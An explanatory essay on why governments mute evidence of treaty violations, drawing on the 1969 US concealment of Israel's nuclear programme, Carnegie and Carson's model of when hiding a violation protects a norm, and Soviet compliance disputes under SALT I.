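# Why governments play down evidence of treaty violations by their partners

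## What counts as playing down a violation

A government that knows a treaty partner is cheating may play it down by keeping the evidence secret, complaining only in private, or telling the public that a question remains open when its own officials consider it settled. The best-documented cases come from arms control, the agreements that limit the weapons states build, test or deploy. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces in the late 1960s. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) counts five agreements signed before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Washington and Moscow signed three more between 1993 and 2010. Other treaties, many of them worldwide, cover chemical, biological and conventional weapons. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe,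 2018) concluded that agreements with no violations are rare, so governments have had to decide many times what to do about a breach.

A violation, strictly speaking, is conduct that breaks an obligation a state has accepted, so much alarming behaviour does not count. A state that never joined a treaty cannot violate it. Breaking a political promise that has no legal force is not a violation either, though the public and the media often miss the difference, as the retired State Department official Edward Ifft observed in *Witness for the Prosecution*. Even preparing to do something forbidden may be lawful. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, bans nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, so a state that readied a test site would not violate it.

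### Monitoring, judgement and response

Three steps lie between a violation and a penalty, and it is easy to run them together.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a treaty party does. Under the US–Soviet treaties, each side relied first on satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means", and later also on data exchanges and on-site inspections. Human sources matter too. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, an official listed such sources as diplomats abroad, international inspectors and dissidents who expose their own governments.

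The compliance judgement is the decision on whether the observed conduct breaks the agreement. Ifft calls this step verification, though in everyday use that word also covers monitoring, and says the decision is made at the political level, not by inspectors in the field. Under the bilateral treaties, inspectors may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the judgement may need information from every source, not just one team's observations. The US–Soviet treaties created no court or agency to make this judgement. Each government drew its own conclusion from the data, and the two could then argue about it in a standing commission. Podvig and Woolf describe the resulting assessments as almost always a matter of judgement, sometimes based on political rather than technical grounds. Most major worldwide treaties have governing bodies that can reach a collective finding, but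 governments sit on those bodies too.

The response is whatever the injured states then do. An enforcer is a state that has evidence of a violation and some power to punish it. Koch and colleagues list its options as inaction, accommodation, a renegotiated agreement, diplomatic pressure, a retaliatory breach, economic sanctions and military measures up to an attack. In three of the four histories they studied, the violator generally cared far more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. By 1927, for example, Britain and France had tired of policing German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles.

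The American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the last step matters because the risk of detection does not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He made this case in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, and again in the article *After Detection* (1961). Even the best satellites will do little to deter a violator that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", as Roberts quotes him in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001).

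The historical evidence that fear of detection and response deters violations is suggestive at best. Koch and colleagues found that this fear restrained Weimar Germany and Saddam Hussein's Iraq to some extent, though neither fully complied. They acknowledge that all four of their cases involve cheating, so the cases cannot show how often the same fear led other states to comply. Detection may also be valuable in its own right. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that critics who cite North Korea's bomb as proof that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed overlook the treaty's role in detecting violations.

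### The forms a muted response can take

A muted response is one that is weaker or less public than the government's private assessment would support, regardless of what its critics wanted it to do. Muted responses range from complete concealment to an open accusation that has no consequences for the violator.

The least visible way to play down a violation is to show the evidence to only a handful of colleagues within the government, so that legislators, allies and perhaps even the departments that handle arms control cannot respond to it. Similarly, officials may let the evidence circulate but never ask for a judgement on compliance, or settle the matter before anyone has to make one.

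Podvig and Woolf describe a likely example from the 2000s. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, neither side could add warheads to an existing type of long-range missile, and a missile counted as a new type only if it differed substantially from the old ones. Russia's multiple-warhead missiles were ageing out of service, and the only replacement in production, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead. In 2007 Russia flight-tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. The treaty's commission then agreed to tell the two apart by distinctive paint or a similar marking on the launcher and a red box on the front of the missile's container. Podvig and Woolf think the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise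 could have. Washington, they write, "apparently made a political decision not to pursue this matter". They infer this from the agreement and quote no internal American finding, so a muted response is probable but not proven. The case is also hard to classify because the agreement brought the missile within the letter of the treaty.

A government that does want the conduct to stop may complain in private. It usually does so through a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest or request, as Britain and the United States did in 1990 over the secret Soviet germ weapons programme. It can also use the treaty commissions, which meet in secret and can discuss classified information. Ifft considers these commissions generally effective, but Roberts quotes a US secretary of defense who called the one for the 1972 US–Soviet agreements "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously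 swept". Both views can be right, because secrecy lets the accuser show more of its evidence and lets the accused back down without humiliation, but it also keeps outsiders from learning whether either has happened.

In public, a government can describe a partner's conduct, in rising order of severity, as an "ambiguity", a "concern", "noncompliance", a "violation" or a "material breach". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as a repudiation of a treaty not permitted by the convention, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Officials who privately believe that a partner has broken a treaty but publicly express only concern are playing down the violation without lying.

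The most visible way to play down a violation is to report it publicly and then not act on it. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reported North Korea's noncompliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Ifft noted about two years later that neither had acted. Judging those governments only by their willingness to name the violation would miss their failure to respond to it.

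### Comparing private belief with public statement

A government's public statements alone rarely show whether it is playing down a violation. In *The Iran Deal Comes with a Familiar False Promise*, Feith (2026) describes a sequence of excuses that he believes democratic leaders tend to make. They first say it is unclear whether a violation has occurred. When they can no longer claim that, they say the violation is not serious, and then that there is no good option for enforcing compliance. Feith is a critic of such agreements, and his article is an opinion piece with examples chosen to fit his argument. Each of the three statements is also sometimes true, so an honest official with thin evidence may say the same thing as an evasive official with strong evidence.

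A government plays down a violation when its officials are more certain or more alarmed internally than its statements and actions suggest. Intelligence assessments, legal opinions, memoranda and minutes show what officials had concluded, how confident they were and when they reached that view. These can be compared with what the government told the violator, its allies, its legislature and the public, and with what it did. Governments sometimes exaggerate instead, expressing more certainty or alarm than their officials did internally. Ifft recalls Cold War enforcers who saw violations where there were none, and governments that felt forced by a media furor to give a verdict before anyone had properly analysed the data.

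The test has limits. Verification depends on sensitive military intelligence, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has warned that most people could not assess the monitoring technologies even with full information. Much of the private record stays closed for decades. Governments also do not hold a single belief. Roberts stresses the competing influences within each government, and a president's public doubts may match one agency's view while contradicting another's. Finally, comparing private and public records misses motivated bias, in which officials sincerely find the evidence weak because they badly want a treaty to survive, so they say the same thing in private and in public.

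A government's silence about a suspected violation does little to show that it is playing the violation down, because silence has several innocent explanations. The evidence may be poor. Finding that another state has broken its obligations "is not a simple matter", an official said in a statement carried by the Acronym Institute, and much of what looks incriminating shows only that a state could break a treaty. Ifft points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could manufacture biological weapons, but having that ability does not violate a treaty.

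The treaty text may also be ambiguous. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 refers to radioactive "debris" in English and "osadki" in Russian. The two words have slightly different meanings and both texts are authentic, which led to disputes over whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe argued over what distinguishes an ambulance from an armoured combat vehicle. Officials who keep quiet about such a case may simply doubt that they would win the argument.

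A government that responds mildly to a trivial breach, such as a late declaration, is not playing it down. States often miss deadlines and submit incorrect data. According to Podvig and Woolf, American and Soviet negotiators designed their monitoring arrangements to catch militarily significant violations in time to respond, though both governments would probably have sought explanations for lesser ones.

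The hardest explanation to assess is that private pressure works better than public accusation. Ifft wants governments to exhaust quiet diplomacy before they publicly allege cheating, and suggests that an offender might sometimes agree to stop without admitting guilt. Scholars of the "managerial" school, who trace most breaches to unclear rules or weak state capacity, would broadly agree, while those who hold the "enforcement" view put more weight on punishment. But a government can claim to be using quiet pressure when it is using none. If the claim is true, the government's private records should show officials asking for a specific change in behaviour, checking whether it came, and considering what to do if it did not. If officials discussed only how to keep the matter out of the newspapers, that is evidence against the claim.

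### The pressures towards silence

Five pressures could explain a muted response. Leaders may value the agreement, or a wider relationship such as détente (the relaxation of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s, with arms control at its centre), more than punishing the breach. They may fear escalation, since an open charge creates demands for action and can prompt reactive violations, in which other states that learn of the breach commit their own. Their intelligence may be in dispute, and a false accusation would make it harder to persuade allies the next time. Proof may expose sources and methods, the people, devices and techniques that intelligence services used to obtain it, and leave the government unable to monitor what the violator does next. At home, a finding of cheating can embarrass the politicians who signed the treaty and help opponents of the next one, although a legislature that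 has heard about the evidence can also force a reluctant government to speak.

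## Israel's nuclear weapons, 1969, and the argument that secrecy can protect a treaty

In 1969 the United States government concluded that Israel had built a nuclear weapon or was about to, and President Richard Nixon chose to tolerate this as long as Israel kept the weapon hidden. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in March 1970, and forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. Israel therefore did not violate the treaty, but it broke a norm, the growing expectation that no more states would acquire nuclear weapons. The case is still relevant to treaties because American officials argued that exposing Israel would lead other states to reject the NPT. Two political scientists have since developed a general theory of when secrecy protects an agreement, with Israel as their main example.

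### How Washington concluded that Israel had the bomb

Israel secretly began building a nuclear research site at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, and the United States worked out its purpose in December 1960. Within months, the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons by the end of the decade, according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006). The Kennedy and Johnson administrations arranged yearly American visits to Dimona, but the Israelis were adept at hiding what they did there. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats in January 1965 that he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to a declassified record in the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). Yet in January 1968 the State Department's official view was still that Israel had not started such a project.

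In November 1968 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Israel had pledged not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke thought this pledge ruled out possessing them, but Rabin said that a state introduced a weapon only by testing it and declaring it publicly. Warnke recalled years later that Rabin's answer made him realise that Israel already had the bomb. In early 1969 the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, warned colleagues that Israel might have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within the year. In April Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary of state for the region, thought Israel might keep every component ready and leave only final assembly and testing undone.

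Most of the intelligence behind these warnings remains classified. Known signs include Israel's purchase of a large quantity of uranium in 1968, air exercises with a nuclear purpose, and preparations to deploy the Jericho missile. Cohen and Burr call the evidence partial and inconclusive, and officials never fully agreed on it. A State Department paper of September 1969, which the CIA and the Pentagon cleared, stated that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) also records that some officials at the time doubted Israel had assembled a complete weapon, though they accepted that it could and soon might.

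### What Nixon and Meir settled

Kissinger, by now Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret policy review in April 1969 and restricted it to a few people at the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA. He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose responsibilities included limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the visits to Dimona.

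Those who did take part agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and halt its weapons programme. But the State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted a tougher line from the outset, with the Phantom jets as the obvious source of leverage. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote on 14 July that a failure to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". His memo is among the documents edited by Burr and Cohen (2014) in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is*...

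Kissinger (1969) made the case for secrecy in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, dated 19 July. He admitted that delivering the jets while ignoring the bomb would make the United States complicit and leave it with "an indefensible record", and that Israel could indirectly reveal what it had without breaking any pledge. But he wrote that Washington could not control the programme and might not want to try. He thought the only achievable goal was to get Israel to keep its weapons secret, and that this would be enough because the programme would have international consequences only once it "becomes public knowledge".

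Kissinger and his colleagues thought Arab states might seek their own weapons, or a Soviet promise of nuclear protection until they could build them. The Soviet government might prefer not to face such requests. It might even "have an incentive not to know" about the Israeli bomb, according to a document quoted in Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*.

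It is unclear how much this reasoning influenced Nixon. Burr and Cohen caution that the memo may be only a working draft, and nothing in the file shows that it reached him. He had already declined to use the Phantoms as leverage. When Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, questioned Rabin on 29 July, they could express deep concern but could not make any threats. Rabin did not answer their questions and later proposed leaving the matter to his prime minister, Golda Meir.

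Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969, and no record of what they agreed has surfaced in either country. Historians have inferred from later documents that Israel agreed not to test or declare a nuclear weapon or otherwise make its arsenal visible, and that the United States agreed to stop pressing it to disarm. The best early evidence is a memo of 7 October in which Kissinger reminded Nixon of having stressed to Meir that Israel should make "no visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and should not begin testing.

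American behaviour fits the reconstruction. In October Rabin assured Washington that Israel would not become a nuclear power, and Kissinger told Nixon that the assurance gave the administration a "rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, some of whom were still trying to schedule one that June. According to the National Security Archive, whatever doubts officials had held in 1969, American intelligence was convinced by 1975 that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain. Officials feared that a leaked admission "would have the effect of fact".

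### A model of when to hide a violation

Kissinger claimed that a breach does most of its damage when others learn of it. In 2018 Carnegie and Carson turned a version of that claim into a formal model in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argued that exposing violations can provoke further violations in response, contrary to a common view in the study of international institutions that exposure strengthens the rules.

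Carnegie and Carson describe two ways in which revealing a violation can lead other states to commit their own. Under the "pessimism mechanism", a state discovers that others break the rule more often than it had thought, concludes that a breach would damage its reputation less, and feels freer to commit one. Carnegie and Carson took this idea from sociologists such as Erving Goffman, who argued that hidden deviance helps to preserve social norms, and from later research on tax compliance and juvenile gangs. Under the "threat mechanism", a state learns that a rival is arming and arms to protect itself, even if its view of the norm hasn't changed. For example, an Israeli bomb might make a distant country more pessimistic about the norm, while Egypt might respond because it felt threatened.

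The model has three states: a possible violator A, an onlooker B and an enforcer E. A decides whether to break the rule. E sees what A did, but B does not. If A has broken the rule, E either publishes its evidence or hides it. If E publishes, A can return to compliance and avoid punishment, or continue and be punished. B then decides whether to break the rule too, knowing about A's breach only if E has published.

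E cares about two things, how many of the other two states comply and the small cost of concealment. Its payoff is

Θ × (number of states complying) − s, if it hides a violation,

and the same without the s if it publishes. Here Θ (theta) is the value E places on each complying state, and s is the cost of hiding. Suppose that Θ is 10 and s is 1, and that B complies as long as it hears nothing.

| Situation | E hides | E publicises |
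|---|---|---|
| A will not reverse, and B violates if told | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
| A will not reverse, and B complies even if told | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Publicity makes A reverse, so B complies too | 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 |

Hiding a violation is better for E than publicizing it only in the top row, where A will not give up its violation and B would commit its own only if it found out about A's. If B would arm anyway because it already suspects A, hiding yields −1 and publicity 0, so E does worse by keeping the secret.

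The model assumes that E knows whether A will back down, but real officials have to guess. With the same numbers, and assuming B will arm if A stays defiant, publicity is worth 20 times the chance that A backs down. E should publish if it puts that chance above 45 per cent. The chance depends partly on how much pressure E is willing to apply.

B's choice can be worked out in the same way. Suppose B values each complying state, itself included, at 5, and gains 3 from having nuclear weapons, plus another 4 in security if A has them too. When A complies, B gets 10 by complying and 8 by arming. When A arms, B gets 5 by complying and 7 by arming. B therefore wants to comply only if A does. This is due to the threat mechanism, because without the 4 points of added security B would comply even if A armed. Carnegie and Carson assume for simplicity that B's benefit from complying does not depend on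 how many others comply, so pessimism plays no role in B's decision. Their case for the pessimism mechanism has to rest on what officials wrote.

The documents support the argument that secrecy can protect a treaty. Henry Owen of the State Department's planning staff warned in February 1969 that if Israel's nuclear capability became known, other capable countries would be more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the NPT. A classified intelligence assessment of 1985 judged that the norm against proliferation might become "psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken". Both judgements were internal, so they were not written to make the policy look better to the public.

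### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 secret weapons programmes that were active after the norm took shape in the late 1960s. For each, they used American records to code whether Washington expected the state to back down, whether it feared reactive violations, and whether it shared or concealed what it knew. They counted the risk of reactive violations as high if American officials expected more than one other state to respond by seeking nuclear weapons or hosting another power's, or if the NPT was still in its fragile first decade. They left out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key documents remain secret, and Syria because Washington knew no more than other governments.

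Carnegie and Carson count five programmes that the United States concealed: those of Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five cases, officials thought a reversal unlikely and the risk of reactive violations high. The United States publicised the other eight. It expected six of these states to yield to pressure: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Libya, Algeria, and Iraq after 1990. It did not expect Brazil or Argentina to yield, but it saw little danger that others would follow them. All 13 cases fit the prediction, although Carnegie and Carson call Pakistan "overdetermined", meaning that the United States had other motives that would also have kept it silent. American aid to Pakistan came to depend on the president certifying that Pakistan had no bomb.

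Brazil shows why an enforcer might publicise a programme it cannot stop. By 1983 American intelligence believed that Brazil could produce highly enriched uranium, a bomb material, by the mid-1990s, and that it would resist any American effort to constrain it. Argentina was the only neighbour likely to respond in kind, and the two countries had been talking about nuclear matters on and off since 1967. Washington therefore had little to fear from exposing the programme. American pressure did not make Brazil comply, and it angered both countries so much that they began to cooperate. Brazil dismantled the programme in 1990 and joined the NPT in 1998.

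In South Korea the danger of reactive violations was as high as in Israel's case, but American leverage was much greater. In 1975 Washington concluded that Seoul was seeking a bomb, and it worried about how Japan, North Korea, China and the Soviet Union would react. The United States was also South Korea's military protector, largest trading partner and a major source of aid. It made loans for nuclear power conditional on South Korea joining the NPT and threatened to cut $225 million a year in military assistance. In January 1976 Seoul suspended talks on buying a plant to extract plutonium, and that December it suspended the whole weapons programme.

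All five concealed programmes broke the norm as Carnegie and Carson define it, but only Iraq belonged to the NPT at the time, so only Iraq could violate the treaty. Carnegie and Carson also count a programme as "publicised" if the United States told other governments privately or authorised leaks, even without an open accusation. American officials avoided criticising South Korea in public, consulted possible nuclear suppliers quietly, and spoke to reporters anonymously. Many people would call that a muted response, even though it worked.

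### Rival explanations

A perfect score on 13 cases is weaker evidence for the theory if the theory influenced the coding. A leak counts as publicity only if officials authorised it, which is hard to establish decades later. The *New York Times* reported in July 1970 that the United States assumed Israel had the bomb, and that American officials were worried about the effect on India, Japan and Sweden. Carnegie and Carson found no evidence that the government had approved the leak, so they coded Israel as concealed. They coded South Korea as publicised partly because similar stories cited "high-ranking Administration officials". They may well be right about both, but a historian who judged the sourcing differently would get a different result.

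The argument depends on whether the violator would back down, but that judgment comes from a government that was also deciding how hard to press. Kissinger thought it politically impossible for an Israeli leader to give up nuclear weapons, and the September paper suggested that it was already too late. Earlier that summer, though, Packard and Richardson had thought pressure worth trying. Nixon ruled out using the jets as leverage before anyone could learn who was right. American officials may have sincerely believed that Israel would not give way, but they had not seriously tested that belief.

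The model also does not justify everything Nixon did. It gives a government a reason to hide a violation from onlookers, but no reason to stop pressing the violator. Carnegie and Carson note that a government can conceal a programme while opposing it privately. Packard wanted to do both. If the United States had only wanted to protect the NPT, it could have kept the secret and still held back the jets.

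Nixon may have cared less about the treaty than the model assumes, which would mean a low Θ. In February 1969 his White House forbade officials to plan any pressure on other countries to sign it. Morton Halperin, who worked on Kissinger's staff, recalled Kissinger telling him that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. Carnegie and Carson reply that Nixon's support for the NPT grew over time, so indifference cannot explain why he went on hiding Israel's arsenal. This reply is more convincing for the later years than for 1969.

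Domestic politics also favored secrecy. Israel had unusually strong support in the United States, and Sisco warned in April 1969 that a real confrontation with Israel would set off an extraordinary political controversy at home. A president who wanted to avoid that controversy had good reason to keep the bomb secret, since public knowledge would have brought demands to act. Carnegie and Carson leave the domestic politics of concealment to future research, so their 13 cases do not rule it out as a cause.

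They do test the idea that Washington shields its friends, and here their evidence is stronger. The United States acted against the nuclear programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on its protection, and concealed India's, although India was not an ally. Iraq was not an ally either, but it is a weaker counter-example than they suggest, because Washington favoured it in its war with Iran for much of the 1980s. American policy on Iraq's programme changed after 1990, when Iraq became an enemy. By then Washington also had far more power to make Iraq comply, so either the loss of friendship or the gain in leverage could explain the change. The two are hard to separate because the states that depend most on the United States are also the ones it can most easily pressure.

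The theory probably describes a consideration that officials wrote down and took seriously in 1969. It is much less clear that this consideration decided the outcome. Nixon's own reasons are missing from the record, and wanting to avoid a quarrel with Israel and its American supporters would have led him to the same policy.

### Whether the secrecy worked

In slides for an early version of their paper, Carnegie and Carson (2014) claimed that concealment had succeeded in Israel's case, with no major leaks until the 1980s and minimal damage to the NPT. The published article discusses the 1970 newspaper story and makes a more cautious claim. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had publicly warned of a future Israeli arsenal as early as 1960. American officials expected more news to leak and hoped only to leave enough doubt to delay other states' weapons by "at least five to ten years". No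 Arab state acquired a bomb in that time, but nobody can show that doubt about Israel's arsenal was the reason.

The official silence also continued long after Israel's arsenal became widely known. A commentary on the National Security Archive's website calls the arsenal the world's worst-kept secret and notes that the US government still goes along with Israel's refusal to acknowledge it. The policy was meant to keep onlookers in doubt, so it lost most of its purpose once they were sure the weapons existed, though official confirmation would arguably still put more pressure on Arab governments than common knowledge does.

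Carnegie and Carson themselves raise the most serious objection to concealment. If onlookers know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. In the earlier example, B gains 2 points by complying if A is honest and loses 2 if A is secretly arming, so when E reports nothing, B will comply only if it thinks A is more likely to be honest than not. If E always published what it found, silence would mean that A was complying, and B could safely comply too. But if E is known to hide the worst cases, B may start arming against a neighbour that has done nothing wrong.

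E cannot solve this problem by promising to publish everything. If it finds a violation that it cannot reverse and that others would copy, it has a strong reason to break the promise, and B knows this. Carnegie and Carson suggest giving more of the monitoring to an international body, which has less freedom to keep secrets. They offer the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible example. After the 1991 Gulf War showed how far Iraq's hidden programme had advanced, governments gave the agency stronger powers, perhaps partly because they had seen that the United States might not disclose everything it knew.

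## Soviet compliance with the first SALT agreements, 1972–1979

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting their strategic weapons, negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Over the next seven years American officials privately questioned eight Soviet practices under the agreements, and by 1979 the State Department regarded all eight as settled. Unlike Israel in 1969, the Soviet Union had accepted obligations that it could break. Critics accused Henry Kissinger of keeping evidence of possible cheating from experts and negotiators in his own government, a more serious charge than keeping it from the public.

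### What the agreements limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles and had no expiry date. Its companion, the five-year Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the number of missile launchers on submarines. It limited launchers because satellites could count launchers more easily than missiles. The agreement let each side replace its missiles with better ones and did not limit the number of warheads. Neither side could convert a silo for a "light" missile into one for a "heavy" missile, a category in which the Soviet Union had 308 launchers.

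The Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973, handled complaints. Its rules barred it from publishing its proceedings unless the American and Soviet commissioners agreed. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, later told senators that neither commissioner could veto Washington's decision to publish. His testimony and that of his successor, Robert Buchheim, appear in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing. The committee attached a State Department report on each dispute.

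The president, not the commissioners, chose what to complain about, after senior officials had compared the intelligence with the text of the agreements. Until the Carter administration, those officials met as the Verification Panel, which Kissinger chaired.

### What the two sides argued about

The United States first raised compliance complaints in the commission at a special session in early 1975. Minutes of a National Security Council (1975) meeting on 5 March show what President Gerald Ford and his advisers privately thought about four of the disputes.

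In 1973 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building extra silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. If they were for ICBMs, they broke the freeze. The Soviet government replied that they were protected posts for controlling launches, and Carl Duckett of the CIA told Ford that his agency had always believed this. William Colby, the CIA's director, was more cautious. He said the Soviets could strip out the equipment and install a missile in about six months, and would eventually have about 150 such silos if they built one at every missile group. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the tunnels and electronics would make this a very expensive way to hide missile silos. The United States closed the matter in early 1977, after further intelligence supported the Soviet explanation.

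The SS-19 was a new Soviet missile, much larger than the light SS-11. In 1972 the United States wanted to define a heavy missile by its volume, but the Soviet negotiators refused. The American delegation then said it would treat any missile "significantly" larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet side rejected this unilateral statement, so it arguably bound only the United States. Kissinger told Ford that "what they are doing is legal", and James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, agreed that the Soviets had violated only the American statement. Such statements, he said, "make you feel good, but not much else". After raising the SS-19 in Geneva, the United States moved the question to the talks on a second agreement, SALT II. That agreement made the SS-19 the upper limit for light missiles.

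The third dispute concerned the SA-5, a Soviet system for shooting down aircraft. The ABM Treaty banned both sides from testing air defences "in an ABM mode", because a large air-defence network might otherwise become a missile defence. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. But the United States had declared in 1972 that it would exempt radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. Colby called the radar "the closest thing to a technical violation we have", while Schlesinger thought the case was truly ambiguous. When the United States raised the matter, the Soviet side denied any forbidden testing, and the tracking stopped soon afterwards. The State Department added that turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would have required far more tests and visible changes to the system, which had not occurred.

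Both agreements also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by satellites and other remote sensors, though they let each side continue its existing practices. Soviet concealment around weapons programmes increased substantially in 1974. The United States could still check compliance, but officials feared that it would lose that ability if the concealment kept growing. Colby showed Ford photographs of netting at a test centre and of a dummy rubber submarine that had bent in the middle. Kissinger said he did not know what the submarine violated. American analysts concluded in early 1975 that the concealment had stopped growing. Two years later they saw a large net over a test silo. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied to the net, but took it down.

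The clearest breach came in early 1976, when the Soviet Union missed the deadline for dismantling 41 older missile launchers. It could have more than 740 launchers on submarines only if it dismantled older ones, and a protocol of July 1974 gave it four months to finish dismantling each one. The Soviets admitted the delay before the Americans could raise it, blamed technical problems, and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had caught up. Graybeal called this the only violation he knew of. Raymond McCrory, a CIA official, said the Soviets had broken only the procedures, since they never had too many working launchers. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether that was at least a technical breach of the agreement, McCrory replied that he was not a lawyer. Graybeal said the procedures were legally binding, which makes this a violation, though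 a minor one.

Accounts differ on when the Soviets caught up. The State Department reported that they met their new deadline of 1 June. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that they falsely claimed to have finished in June and did not finish until October. The department acknowledged only "minor procedural discrepancies", and the government deleted parts of the testimony on the subject before releasing it.

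The Soviets had complaints too. From 1973, American crews covered some missile silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet, far larger than the ones they had used before. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. Graybeal considered the shelters the only legitimate Soviet complaint.

Ford's advisers were not noticeably more alarmed in private in March 1975 than the State Department was in public in 1979. This counts against the idea that they had secretly concluded the Soviet Union was cheating on a serious scale. But their judgement depended on intelligence, and since 1972 Kissinger's staff had been restricting who could see it.

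### The intelligence "hold"

The main evidence for these restrictions comes from the House Select Committee on Intelligence, led by Representative Otis Pike, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. The House voted to withhold the committee's report until the White House had censored it, but the *Village Voice* published most of a leaked copy in February 1976. *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992), which gives a fuller text, has a short section on SALT with footnotes that quote CIA records.

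According to one of these records, a member of Kissinger's staff telephoned the CIA in October 1972 to say that Kissinger wanted to avoid any written judgement that the Soviets had violated the agreements. The caller said that if the CIA's director suspected a violation, he should write to Kissinger, and the National Security Council would decide. This makes the surviving record harder to interpret, because the instruction discouraged analysts from writing down their suspicions.

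The CIA could also place an item on "hold". This meant that it showed the intelligence to a few named people and left it out of its regular reports until Kissinger or his representative released it. The committee counted 12 such items. It gave start and end dates for only some of them, including these six:

| Placed on hold | Released | Days held |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 1973 | 8 August 1973 | 50 |
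| 29 June 1974 | 17 December 1974 | 171 |
| 26 July 1974 | 17 December 1974 | 144 |
| 11 September 1974 | 17 December 1974 | 97 |
| 8 October 1974 | 17 December 1974 | 70 |
| 22 October 1974 | 17 December 1974 | 56 |

Another list in the same report has slightly different dates and includes an item held from 23 September 1974. The committee said some holds lasted more than six months, but none of the holds with listed dates did.

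The 1973 item is the best documented. After 24 days Edward Proctor, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, warned that the delay was making people suspect that someone was withholding important information. Nobody had told William Rogers, the secretary of state; U. Alexis Johnson, the chief SALT negotiator; or Graybeal, who would have to raise any complaint in Geneva. Proctor also wrote that, after Watergate, the CIA had a duty to make sure President Nixon knew about the restrictions and approved them.

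A CIA letter attached to a White House memo by Marsh and Hyland (1975) shows that the 1973 item concerned Soviet silos. The item was probably an early report on the silos that later turned out to be launch-control posts. If so, Kissinger was right that the evidence needed more study, but that does not explain why he withheld it from the officials who would have to deal with the Soviets about it.

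Kissinger defended himself at a press conference on 9 December 1975. The committee quotes him as saying that the Verification Panel's members had received all the relevant intelligence immediately, that their decisions had been unanimous, and that nobody had objected to how he handled the information. He also said that no hold had lasted more than two months. The dates show that at least one hold lasted longer, and Proctor's memo shows concern inside the CIA. The evidence against his claim of unanimity is weaker. In January 1975 a panel member wrote that, "upon further consideration", he was worried about a decision not to raise the air-defence tests. The member may well have agreed to the decision at the meeting, and the United States did raise the tests with the Soviets.

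There was also a reasonable case for some secrecy. William Hyland, a senior aide to Kissinger, testified that the press had published American negotiating positions before anyone could present them to the Russians, and that newspapers had printed false stories about Soviet compliance. He and Jack Marsh, another White House aide, argued in their memo that the committee's selection of documents gave a misleading picture of the hold procedure. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, also wanted restrictions. In October 1972 he told Proctor to keep sensitive SALT findings inside the building until the agency was ready for them to spread "all over town". Proctor had raised the issue because State Department and military intelligence chiefs felt obliged to inform their superiors.

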